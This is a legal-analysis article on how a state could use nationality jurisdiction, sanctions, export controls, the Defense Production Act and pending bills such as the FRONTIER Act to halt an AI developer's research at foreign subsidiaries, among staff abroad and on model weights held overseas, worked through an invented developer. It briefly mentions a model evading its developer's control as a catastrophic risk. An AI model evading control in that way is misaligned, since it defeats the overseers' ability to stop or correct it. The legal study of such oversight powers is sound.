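# Nationality-based jurisdiction over AI developers' foreign subsidiaries, staff and assets

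## Nationality as a ground for regulating an AI developer abroad

A government may decide that an AI developer must immediately stop a line of research at every site. It can send inspectors or go to court at home, but the developer may also own a research company in one foreign country, have citizens of the home state working in another, and keep copies of its model weights (the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work) on servers in a third. If AI systems do most of the research, it can continue even after the staff stop working, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

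The nationality principle of international law, also called active personality, allows a state to regulate the conduct of its own nationals, both people and companies, outside its territory. It gives the home state, meaning the state whose nationality the developer's parent company has, its firmest legal claim over work abroad. The claim's practical value depends on who counts as a national and on what the state can do about a national who is in another country.

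### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes the definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law. The American Law Institute, a private body of US judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of the law in 2018. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make law for given persons, property or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance, for example by arrest or seizure.

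UC Davis School of Law's *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)*, written by one of the Restatement's drafters, explains that under section 432 a state may not enforce its law in another state's territory without that state's consent. US marshals therefore cannot shut down computers in a London laboratory without the UK's consent. They can act in the United States against a person who controls something abroad, however, so the line between domestic and foreign enforcement is less sharp than the rule suggests. US courts have ordered people in the United States to hand over information held in other countries, and foreign governments have not protested these orders as enforcement on their territory. When Microsoft fought one such warrant up to the Supreme Court, several foreign governments, including Ireland, filed briefs, but none described the warrant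 as enforcement on foreign soil.

Adjudication matters less for stopping research. Apart from immunities, the same drafter finds almost no limits on adjudication in customary international law (the rules formed by what states do in the belief that the law requires or allows it). Ryngaert thinks custom could potentially limit it.

A state can forbid one of its citizens in London to continue an experiment, and the citizen breaks that state's law by continuing. But the state can't punish the citizen until the citizen or some of their property comes within its reach, or until the host state (where the subsidiary, staff or weights are) agrees to help.

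### The grounds for making law abroad

For lawmaking the rules are much looser. In the *Lotus* case of 1927 the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice treated states as largely free to legislate for events abroad unless some rule forbade it. Practice has since moved, according to Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), towards requiring a real link with the state that wants to regulate. Section 407 of the Restatement calls for a "genuine connection between the subject of the regulation and the state seeking to regulate". Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define "genuine" any further. In practice states rely on six grounds, for which Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives examples:

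- Territory: people, property and conduct inside the state's borders, whatever anyone's nationality.
- Effects: conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside the state, as when foreign firms fix prices in its market.
- Nationality: the conduct of the state's own nationals abroad.
- Passive personality: conduct abroad that harms the state's nationals, a ground that states accept most readily for terrorism.
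- The protective principle: conduct abroad by foreigners against the state's security or a few other basic interests, with espionage and counterfeiting as the classic cases.
- Universality: a short list of offences, such as piracy, genocide and torture, that any state may prohibit without any link to them.

A government can establish nationality with a passport or a certificate of incorporation. If it is worried about dangerous AI, it might prefer the effects ground or the protective principle, since neither depends on who does the research, but both are harder to justify. Li (2022), in *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, accepts that effects jurisdiction is probably settled in competition law but doubts that it can extend to climate change, because greenhouse gases have effects everywhere and so every state could regulate every emitter. The same objection applies to a claim that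 AI research anywhere endangers people everywhere. Li finds that scholars accept the protective principle for trade restrictions only where there is good evidence of a direct threat to national security. Help for a known weapons programme might qualify, but most export controls and sanctions would not. A government might pass that test if it produced strong evidence about one particular model, though other states could dispute the evidence.

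### What the nationality principle covers

Under section 410 of the Restatement, international law recognises a state's jurisdiction to make law for "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory" (quoted in Criddle, *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, 2024). The usual justification is that nationals owe their state obedience even when they are abroad (American Society of International Law, *Benchbook on International Law*, 2014). Li calls nationality jurisdiction arguably the oldest kind, older than firm control over territory. Criddle attacks most lawmaking for people abroad as a form of empire, but does not object to a state governing its own expatriates if it gives them full political rights at home.

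Many states use the power sparingly. Some apply it only to serious crimes, and some only to acts that are also crimes in the country where they took place (dual criminality). Li attributes these limits to comity (courtesy between states) rather than legal duty, although at least one German writer disagrees. On Li's view, the United States could forbid its citizens in London from working on a model even if the research was lawful in Britain.

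The principle may also extend to residents. Section 410 mentions only nationals, but its comments, translated by the Japanese research group 対外関係法第4リステイトメント研究会 (2025) in *アメリカ合衆国対外関係法第4リステイトメント（3）*, add that some states also regulate their residents abroad, at least for certain purposes, and that international law increasingly accepts this. Li regards the extension to permanent residents as rather firmly established. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the UK Bribery Act both bind residents as well as citizens, and other states have not protested. One weakness of the extension is that residents normally cannot vote for the legislature that binds them. Residence is also a much weaker link for staff who have moved, such as a US permanent resident who has lived in London for years, than for one who is only there for a conference.

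The host state keeps its own jurisdiction. Britain has territorial jurisdiction over everyone in a London laboratory, including Americans. An American researcher there can therefore be under an American prohibition and a contrary British duty at the same time, and customary law currently has no rule for ranking the two. Under section 403 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, a state could not exercise jurisdiction unreasonably and had to give way where another state's interest was clearly greater. The *Restatement (Fourth)* found that state practice did not support such case-by-case weighing as a matter of international law. Ryngaert agrees about custom but would bring reasonableness back through general principles, including non-intervention and proportionality.

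International law only permits the home state to regulate conduct abroad; the state still needs its own statute covering that conduct. US courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Ryngaert points out that where Congress has been clear, the courts apply the statute even if it conflicts with international law. An American developer arguing that an order goes too far will therefore find international law more useful in a foreign court, or when a foreign government invokes it, than in a US court.

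### How a company gets its nationality

People acquire a nationality by birth, descent or naturalisation. For companies, Li names two widely accepted tests, the state under whose law the company was incorporated and the seat from which its managers run it. The two tests usually give the same result, but a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands with its head office in San Francisco is Caymanian under the first and American under the second. A more disputed test is control, under which a company takes the nationality of whoever owns or directs it. The United States has at times used this test to treat foreign subsidiaries as American, and the countries where those subsidiaries were incorporated have objected.

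The leading authority against control is the *Barcelona Traction* judgment (International Court of Justice, 1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911 to build up an electricity system in Catalonia, and it worked through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium said that Belgians held as much as 88 per cent of the shares, and it sought redress from Spain for the shareholders' losses. It did so by trying to exercise diplomatic protection, the right of a state to bring a claim against another state for a wrong to one of its nationals.

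The judges rejected Belgium's claim because any wrong was done to the company, and the company was Canadian. Under ordinary company law, a company and its shareholders have separate rights, and the shareholders have no right to the company's assets while it exists. To determine the company's nationality, the judges applied what they called the traditional rule, which assigns a company to the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office. They recognized that some states also require, for example, local management or a substantial local shareholding before they will protect a company, but no such test had found general acceptance. The company was clearly Canadian under the traditional rule, since it had been under Canadian law and kept its registered office, accounts and share registers in Canada for more than 50 years.

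The size of the Belgian stake made no difference. The judges reasoned that if ownership counts at all, it is hard to explain why an owner of 90 per cent should have protection and an owner of 1 per cent should not. Shares in international companies are scattered and change hands often, so different governments would bring competing claims, and nobody investing abroad could be sure of their legal position.

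On this reasoning, a research company formed in England is British even if a Delaware company owns all its shares. The American owner has a shareholder's rights, such as the right to replace the directors, but its ownership does not make the English company American.

*Barcelona Traction* does not quite settle whether a state may regulate a company abroad, because the judges were deciding who may sue on a company's behalf. A state that cannot sue for a company might still, in principle, be able to regulate it. The European Community extended the rule to regulation in 1982, when it cited the judgment in a protest against American export rules that bound US-owned subsidiaries in Europe. Li considers the extension still contested, partly because European governments have not protested against other American rules of the same kind. It still seems right. The judges were worried about competing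 governments, and that worry applies more strongly to regulation than to lawsuits, since a company can tolerate two states suing on its behalf but cannot obey two contradictory orders.

National courts sometimes disregard a company's separate existence, or "lift the corporate veil", in cases of fraud or where someone is using the company to escape a legal obligation. The International Court of Justice accepted that international law allows the same exception in special circumstances. The case for applying it would be much stronger against a developer that moved its research into a new foreign shell company the week before an order than against one whose foreign subsidiary has its own staff, premises and history.

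This analysis depends on the subsidiary being a separate legal person. A foreign branch is legally part of the parent company, so states have mostly accepted that it shares the parent's nationality. Li notes that, on the prevailing reading, EU sanctions law likewise covers the foreign branches of EU companies but generally not their foreign subsidiaries. Two London laboratories doing the same work for the same American owner can therefore differ in nationality because one was set up as a branch and the other as a subsidiary, a choice probably made for tax reasons or to limit liability.

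### An invented developer

A hypothetical AI developer has a Delaware parent company. The parent wholly owns a UK research subsidiary, a separate British company with 200 staff: 30 US citizens, 10 US permanent residents and 160 others. It also owns 40 per cent of a joint venture in Singapore, which a local partner runs. The parent holds a copy of the developer's model weights in Virginia, the subsidiary holds one on rented servers in Norway, and the venture holds one on its own servers in Singapore. The US government orders a 90-day halt to all research with the model and requires every holder of the weights to lock them for the same period.

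If its managers are also based in the United States, the parent is a US national under either accepted test, and the Virginia copy is on US territory. The only doubt about these two is whether Congress has passed a suitable statute, but the rest of the developer raises harder questions.

| Part of the developer | Link to the United States | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| UK subsidiary, as a company | A US parent owns all of it | Can the order bind the subsidiary itself, or only the parent that appoints its directors? |
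| 30 US citizens in the UK | Citizenship | Does the order bind them personally, even if their British employer tells them to keep working? |
| 10 US permanent residents in the UK | Immigration status, while they live abroad | Does US law treat them like the citizens at the next desk? |
| 160 other staff in the UK | No personal link | Can the United States reach them through the American technology they use? |
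| Singapore joint venture | A US company owns 40 per cent | Is a minority stake enough, when a local partner makes the decisions? |
| Weights in Norway | A US parent owns the company that rents the servers | Whom must the United States order to lock them, and what if the subsidiary or the server owner refuses? |
| Weights in Singapore | Their American origin, and the 40 per cent stake | Does any US claim follow the weights themselves once another company holds them? |

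## The statutes a government could use, and whom each one binds

Congress has not enacted a statute for halting AI research. If the US government wanted to order its nationals in London to stop working on a model, it would have to rely on three older statutes, meant for sanctions, exports and defence production, or wait for one of several pending bills to become law.

### When a federal statute applies abroad

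Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, worked in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company, which dismissed him. He sued for discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and lost in the Supreme Court in 1991. Congress could have protected American employees of American companies abroad, but the Court found no clear sign in Title VII that it had done so. The Court was applying the presumption against extraterritoriality, which is the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States. It can equally defeat a case against a US citizen.

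Congress amended Title VII later that year to include US citizens who work in a foreign country in the definition of "employee", as Transnational Litigation Blog explains. The amendment does not cover foreign employers that no American company controls, or discrimination that the host country's law requires. Congress could draft a halt on AI research in much the same way, by expressly covering citizens abroad, choosing a control test for their employers and specifying what happens when local law conflicts with the halt.

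Courts now apply the presumption in two steps. They first look for a clear indication that a provision applies abroad, usually in its text but also in its context, history and structure. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the European Community accused an American tobacco company of taking part in a money-laundering scheme and sued under RICO, the federal racketeering statute. The Supreme Court held that RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad as far as the underlying crimes do, since Congress had expressly extended some of those crimes to foreign conduct. But it found no such indication in the separate provision that allows private lawsuits, so the claim failed. A drafter therefore can't assume that one clause about foreign conduct will cover a whole act, and may need separate clauses for the duty to stop, the power to demand records and the penalty.

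If a statute does not clearly indicate that it applies abroad, the court identifies the provision's "focus" and uses it to decide whether the case is domestic. *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) concerned investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia and alleged fraud that took place partly in Florida. The investors lost because the Court decided that the securities law focused on purchases and sales, which had happened abroad. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case, five of the nine justices added that conduct relevant to the focus must take place in the United States. The other four considered the focus of trademark law to be consumer confusion, and would have required only that American consumers be confused.

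*Abitron* matters for AI because a government will usually be worried about harm at home, and the majority's rule makes it much harder to apply a statute abroad on that basis. Under the minority's approach, the government might have argued that a halt statute focuses on danger to Americans, wherever the research takes place. If Congress provided only that "no person may train a model covered by a halt order", a citizen training one in London would have a good defence. If the statute also prohibited directing the work, a manager in San Francisco who told the London team to continue would have a weaker one, because the manager gave the instructions in the United States.

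Government lawyers would probably cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of Americans who had plotted abroad to defraud a shipping company owned by the US government. The statute didn't mention foreign conduct, but the Court thought that limiting it to American soil would defeat much of its purpose. Lower courts still apply *Bowman* to crimes against the government itself. A halt order might qualify, since developers could defeat it by moving their research to London, but a prosecutor would be relying on an old exception despite several recent decisions that require a clear indication that a statute applies abroad.

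An agency can also state a statute's geographic scope in its regulations. The Supreme Court used to apply its ordinary rules of deference to such readings. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it abandoned the main rule, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The effect on questions of geographic scope is uncertain, according to Transnational Litigation Blog.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

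Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President can then block, regulate, prohibit or compel many dealings in property, including its use and transfer. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

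The Act covers persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a phrase Congress did not define. Treasury regulations under the Act usually bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies formed under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They usually do not bind a US company's British subsidiary, but the sanctions on Iran and Cuba also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control.

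These powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, so the Act is easier to use against a developer's foreign operations than against its headquarters. The hypothetical developer's UK subsidiary is a foreign national, so the copy of the weights it holds in Norway meets this test, as do its contracts with its American parent and American staff. Read literally, the Act could let the President prohibit the parent from sending the subsidiary money or new versions of the model, and prohibit the 30 American citizens in London from working for it.

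The Virginia copy is more difficult. If the parent has licensed the weights to its UK subsidiary, the government can argue that the subsidiary has an interest in the same weights, and sanctions regulations define "interest" very broadly. If the parent has licensed them to nobody abroad, the government might have to rely on the parent's foreign shareholders alone, and would then face the objection raised against the Belgian shareholders in *Barcelona Traction*, that the assets belong to the company. The requirement of a foreign threat causes a similar problem. An attempt by foreign spies to steal the weights would meet it, and dangerous research at the London laboratory might, but a model that is dangerous because of what an American company did in California fits the requirement poorly.

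Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from the Act in 1988, and in 1994 it widened the exemption to cover them in any format or medium. In 2020, President Trump tried to use the Act to shut down the video app TikTok in the United States. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because of this exemption, since users exchange films, photographs and other information through the app.

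A developer would argue that model weights are informational too, because they are a list of numbers that anyone can copy and send. The government could reply that people use weights to run a machine and do not read them. It could also cite Treasury regulations, which limit the exemption to materials already finished at the time of the transaction. On that reading, an American could send a finished paper to the London laboratory but could not do new research for it. Congress also excluded certain exports that other laws already control on security grounds. No court has settled how the exemption and its limits apply to weights. An order against research services would be legally safer than one against publishing papers or releasing weights.

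In February 2026 the Supreme Court also limited the Act, holding by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs. The administration had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Act does not mention tariffs or duties and that no earlier President had used it to impose them. He and two other justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authority from Congress for a power of great economic and political importance. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

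The decision does not affect the core of the sanctions power. The Act's text includes both "prohibit" and "use", so a ban on using a foreign subsidiary's weights has a stronger legal basis than a tariff did. The risk is in stretching the Act to cover a wholly American laboratory by treating a few foreign shareholders as a foreign interest, or a domestic accident as a foreign threat. At least six justices have now shown that they will read the Act closely even when the President invokes an emergency.

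### The Export Control Reform Act

Sanctions focus on the parties to a transaction, whereas the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits exports of dual-use goods and technology, which are civilian products that also have military or similar uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Act, while the State Department handles weapons under a different statute. Commerce can require a licence for national-security or foreign-policy reasons without a declared emergency, and Cremean expects courts to uphold its decisions on exports.

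The Act contains two powers with very different reach. One covers the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner moves them. This is item-based jurisdiction, which applies to a technology because of its origin or inputs, whoever holds it. Cremean notes that an American product remains subject to controls on who may receive it and for what use even if Commerce has not put it on its main control list. The UK subsidiary, its British staff and the Singapore venture can therefore all come under US rules because they hold American technology, even though none of them is American.

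This power covers transfers much better than it covers use. Commerce could require the parent to get a licence before sending new weights or code to London, and the subsidiary to get one before giving another company the copy it holds in Norway. But if that copy went to Norway lawfully last year, continuing to run it there is not an export. The lack of updates would gradually hurt the research, but that is little help to a government that wants to stop the research immediately.

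Permanent controls on a new technology also take preparation. To identify a technology as "emerging", officials must consider its development in other countries, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad, as the Act requires. Cremean thinks agencies had imposed so few controls on AI software because many would do badly on this test. Commerce can avoid much of the delay with an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. The letter must still concern something the Act lets Commerce control.

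The other power covers people. It lets Commerce control the activities of US persons "wherever located", even if they handle no American technology at all. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual (chiefly refugees and people with asylum), a company organized under US law with its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. "Wherever located" is just the sort of phrase that overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality, and the 30 citizens and 10 permanent residents in London all fall within the definition. The difficulty is that their activities must relate to one of six specific subjects:

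- missiles
- nuclear explosives
- biological and chemical weapons
- complete factories that make the precursors of chemical weapons
- maritime nuclear projects of other countries
- foreign military, security, or intelligence services

The last entry covered only military intelligence services until Congress widened it in December 2022. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, and Commerce cannot add it by regulation.

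Most of a developer's civilian research therefore falls outside this power. Suppose the London staff are training a general model that turns out to be good at biology. The government could argue that their work "relates to" biological weapons because someone might misuse the model to make one. But that argument would also cover nearly all teaching and research in microbiology, and the requirement that activities relate to *specific* weapons would no longer limit the power. The government's case is stronger if the staff know that a particular customer wants the model for a weapons programme, or if they are using it to design pathogens themselves.

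A contract with a foreign army or intelligence agency fits the list better. The statute doesn't limit "foreign" to hostile countries, so work for Britain's Ministry of Defence could qualify if Commerce chose to regulate it. Even then, Commerce could stop the Americans' part in that contract but not the laboratory's other research. Congress could fill this gap with a short amendment adding the development of specified AI models as a seventh subject, since the statute already extends the power abroad.

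### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the weakest of the three for this purpose. When the President considers it necessary for national defence, the government can make companies accept certain orders and perform them ahead of other work. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities. It can demand information about industry under a separate provision, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers from time to time, so a government would first have to check that the power it wanted was still in force.

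Congress designed these powers to get things produced. An official might try to stop a training run indirectly, by ordering a data centre to give all its capacity to government work or by allocating chips to other users. The word "allocate" is broad enough to make this arguable. But a developer could fairly object that Congress gave the President control of scarce supplies to help the country make more of what it needed, not to ban research. After the tariffs decision, courts are likely to take that objection seriously. The penalties are also light, with a maximum of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine for most violations.

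The Act probably does not reach conduct abroad. Its powers to set priorities and allocate supplies contain no phrase like "wherever located", and practice suggests that officials read them as domestic. When the Pentagon wants priority from factories in allied countries, it relies on security-of-supply arrangements with their governments, including the UK's, under which local companies voluntarily agree to put American orders first. It would have little need for these arrangements if it could send a binding order. A US parent might still have to act at home in ways that affect its London laboratory, for instance by taking back computing capacity in Virginia that it rents to the subsidiary. The Act would not bind the subsidiary itself or the American citizens on its staff.

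### Bills before Congress

The pending bills would replace these improvised powers with one designed for dangerous models. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, July 2026). In September, before any text was public, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Blocking a release would keep a model from customers, but the developer could still use it internally for research.

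The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed about who must obey. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The July text defines a "frontier developer" as an entity, American or not, that operates in interstate or foreign commerce and has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

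The bill counts affiliates' revenue and AI spending towards the thresholds for a "large" or "very large" developer, which has extra duties. The sponsors' guide, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, mentions affiliates only in connection with these thresholds. But an emergency order under the bill also binds the developer, "each affiliate", their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The order takes effect once the government serves it on the developer, and it normally extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Anyone bound by the order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

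The invented developer's 90-day halt would begin with a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days. If the danger is too pressing to wait, the Secretary can issue this order without first giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding.

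The bill's drafting leaves two gaps for foreign subsidiaries. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Such definitions normally cover direct control as well. Read literally, this one excludes a company that the parent owns directly, such as the UK subsidiary. Congress surely did not intend this, and a court might read the definition more broadly. If it did not, the government would have to show that the subsidiary was acting in concert with its parent. The bill also does not define "control", so it is unclear whether the 40 per cent stake in Singapore amounts to control.

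The other problem is the presumption against extraterritoriality. Neither the definitions nor the section on emergency orders mentions conduct outside the United States. The references to "foreign commerce" will not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in both Boureslan's case and *Morrison* that such general language does not extend a statute abroad. The government could argue that Congress intended "each affiliate" to cover a whole multinational group, but the words could equally refer only to the group's American companies. A court could well hold that the order binds the Delaware parent but not the laboratory in London.

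The parent could still face criminal liability if the laboratory carried on, because the bill makes it a crime to wilfully direct, induce or procure a violation. An executive in San Francisco who does so acts on American soil. A defence lawyer would argue that there is no violation to direct if the order never bound the laboratory. Congress could prevent this argument by adding that the order binds affiliates "wherever organized or located".

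The July text would also make an emergency order the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a developer's work on a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could use another statute for this purpose only if it expressly referred to the section on emergency orders. Enacting the bill with this clause could therefore rule out sanctions and export controls in the cases where a government would most want them, while leaving it unclear how far the new power would reach abroad. Export controls imposed for a different reason, such as espionage, would still be available.

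Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The comparison covers powers, timing and who does the testing, but not affiliates or conduct abroad.

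Those omissions matter less for a law that licenses the release of models than for one that bans research. A regulator can refuse any developer access to the American market, wherever it did the work, and the refusal takes effect inside the United States. But the refusal does not by itself stop a laboratory in London from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing that problem. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast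 a developer's capabilities grow or what resources it puts into development, and could require meaningful human oversight. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Emergency halts would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

A limit on growth in capabilities would have to cover the whole corporate group, since a developer could otherwise exceed it through a foreign subsidiary. Congress would need to apply the limit to the group's combined research and say expressly that this includes work abroad. The United States could make the parent open its California offices to government evaluators, but compulsory inspections in London would need the UK's consent.

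### The EU, the UK and China

EU sanctions regulations normally apply to everyone in EU territory, nationals of member states anywhere, companies formed under a member state's law anywhere, and any company for business done at least partly in the EU. Foreign subsidiaries generally fall outside this scope, but since June 2024 EU parents have had to use their "best efforts" to ensure that non-EU companies they own or control do not undermine the main sanctions on Russia. Because the duty falls on the EU parent, it avoids the dispute over the subsidiary's nationality.

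British sanctions under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 work similarly. They apply to anyone's conduct in the UK and to the conduct anywhere of "United Kingdom persons", meaning British nationals and bodies formed under UK law. The invented developer's London subsidiary is a United Kingdom person, so the sanctions would also apply to a branch it opened in Dubai. They would not apply to a separate Dubai company, though they would still bind its British employees as individuals.

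Both systems exist to pressure foreign governments, companies and people. They show whom European and British legislators are willing to bind abroad, but neither contains an obvious power to halt a domestic AI developer's research in its foreign offices.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 relies more directly on nationality. It covers the transfer of controlled goods, technology, services and data out of China. It also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreign individuals or organisations, so a Chinese engineer might need a licence to explain a controlled technique to a foreign colleague. Article 44 makes people and organisations outside China liable if they break the law's rules and endanger Chinese national security. Like the American control of items, the law governs the transfer of technology that is on a control list or falls under a catch-all rule. It does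 not give Beijing a general power over what a Chinese citizen in Singapore works on, although the government has other ways to pressure its citizens and companies.

The EU AI Act of 2024 hardly uses nationality. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and mostly does not apply to a French developer that sells only in Asia. The European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer forced to withdraw a model from European users could go on improving it in Europe or anywhere else.

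### The American powers set against the four targets

The table shows how the American powers apply to the parts of a developer outside the United States. "Citizens" and "non-citizens" refer to staff working abroad. The FRONTIER Act row is based on the Act's July text.

| Power | Foreign subsidiary | Citizens | Non-citizens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Usually not bound itself, but the government can cut off its dealings with the US parent | Bound, if the work involves property with a foreign interest | Permanent residents usually bound; others generally not | Can stop use and transfer by persons bound, if there is a foreign interest and the informational exemption does not apply |
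| Export Control Reform Act: items | Bound as a holder of American technology | Bound in the same way | Bound in the same way | Covers movement to a new country or holder, but not continued use of a copy lawfully there |
| Export Control Reform Act: activities of US persons | Not bound if formed under foreign law | Bound, but only for the six listed subjects | Permanent residents and protected individuals bound like citizens; others not | No direct control, only through the people who work with them |
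| Defense Production Act | Probably not bound | Probably not bound | Not bound | Only through what the parent does in the United States |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | Affiliates bound, but with a flawed definition and no mention of conduct abroad | Bound if they know of the order and act in concert with the developer; reach abroad doubtful | Same rule as for citizens, with a weaker claim in international law | Order extends to modified and derived models, but only in the hands of persons bound |

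## Reaching foreign subsidiaries through ownership and control

An order to "US persons" would bind the hypothetical developer's Delaware parent but leave its UK subsidiary, a British company, free to continue. Legislators have closed this gap in three ways. They can treat the subsidiary as if it were American, make the parent responsible for what the subsidiary does, or forbid their own nationals to approve or assist its work. American sanctions and investment rules use all three methods, and the EU has its own version of the second. None of these rules would currently stop AI research, but Congress could borrow their wording for a law that would.

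### Treating the subsidiary as American

The simplest method is to include foreign subsidiaries in the definition of who must obey. The Treasury did so in 1942, Li notes, when it extended wartime controls to any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that Americans owned or controlled. The sanctions on Cuba still use almost the same words. The eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* gives the current definition, which covers US citizens and residents, American organisations, and any organisation in the world that they own or control. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations.)

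The definition sets no minimum share. It also doesn't mention indirect ownership, but the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), counts it. The commentary *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1* points out that in one case OFAC treated a Chinese company as subject to US jurisdiction because an American owner held it through a company in the British Virgin Islands.

OFAC has also enforced the definition directly against a foreign company. CWT B.V., a Dutch travel company, came under majority American ownership in 2006. OFAC accused it of providing services for travel to and from Cuba, mostly through offices outside the United States. CWT settled in 2014 for almost $6 million, so no court ruled on the American claim of jurisdiction. Li finds that sanctions cases against companies nearly always end in a settlement.

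Congress used a different version for Iran in 2012. Section 560.215 of the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* prohibits a foreign company that a US person owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that an American could not do. "Knowingly" includes having reason to know. The prohibition binds the foreign company, but the Treasury collects the civil penalty from the American owner. Li describes the owner's liability as strict, so the owner is liable even if it told its subsidiary to stay out of Iran. The Treasury explained in the Federal Register (2012), the US government's official gazette, that owners could avoid penalties by selling the subsidiary, or ending their business with it, by 6 February 2013.

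According to *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran sanctions programme is the only one under IEEPA that extends most of its prohibitions to every foreign company that Americans own or control. The Cuba rule rests on an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act.

If Congress wrote the Iran rule into a research halt, the London company would itself break American law by training the model during the 90 days. The parent would owe the penalty, even if managers in California had ordered the training to stop. That would give the parent a strong reason to make sure its orders were followed. But IEEPA's maximum civil penalty is normally a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is greater. A training run inside a company has no price to double, as an oil sale does, so the halt would need its own penalty, such as the $10 million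 a day in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

The Iran rule's general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, would be worth copying. The Treasury issued it after the 2015 nuclear agreement to let these subsidiaries do most kinds of business with Iran, and revoked it in 2018. A halt could include a similar licence for the work needed to lock the weights or shut down experiments safely, without Congress having to foresee every case. Li adds that by licensing this business the United States was still claiming authority over the subsidiaries.

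### Making the parent responsible

The US outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Its central provision, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Actions of a controlled foreign entity*, requires a US person to take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making investments that the US person could not lawfully make itself. The rule imposes no duty on the foreign company itself.

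If the subsidiary makes a forbidden investment anyway, the Treasury considers what the parent did to prevent this, including whether it signed compliance agreements with the subsidiary, used its rights as a shareholder, trained staff, and set up and tested internal controls. Unlike under the Iran rule, a parent that did all of this has a good defence even if the subsidiary deceived it.

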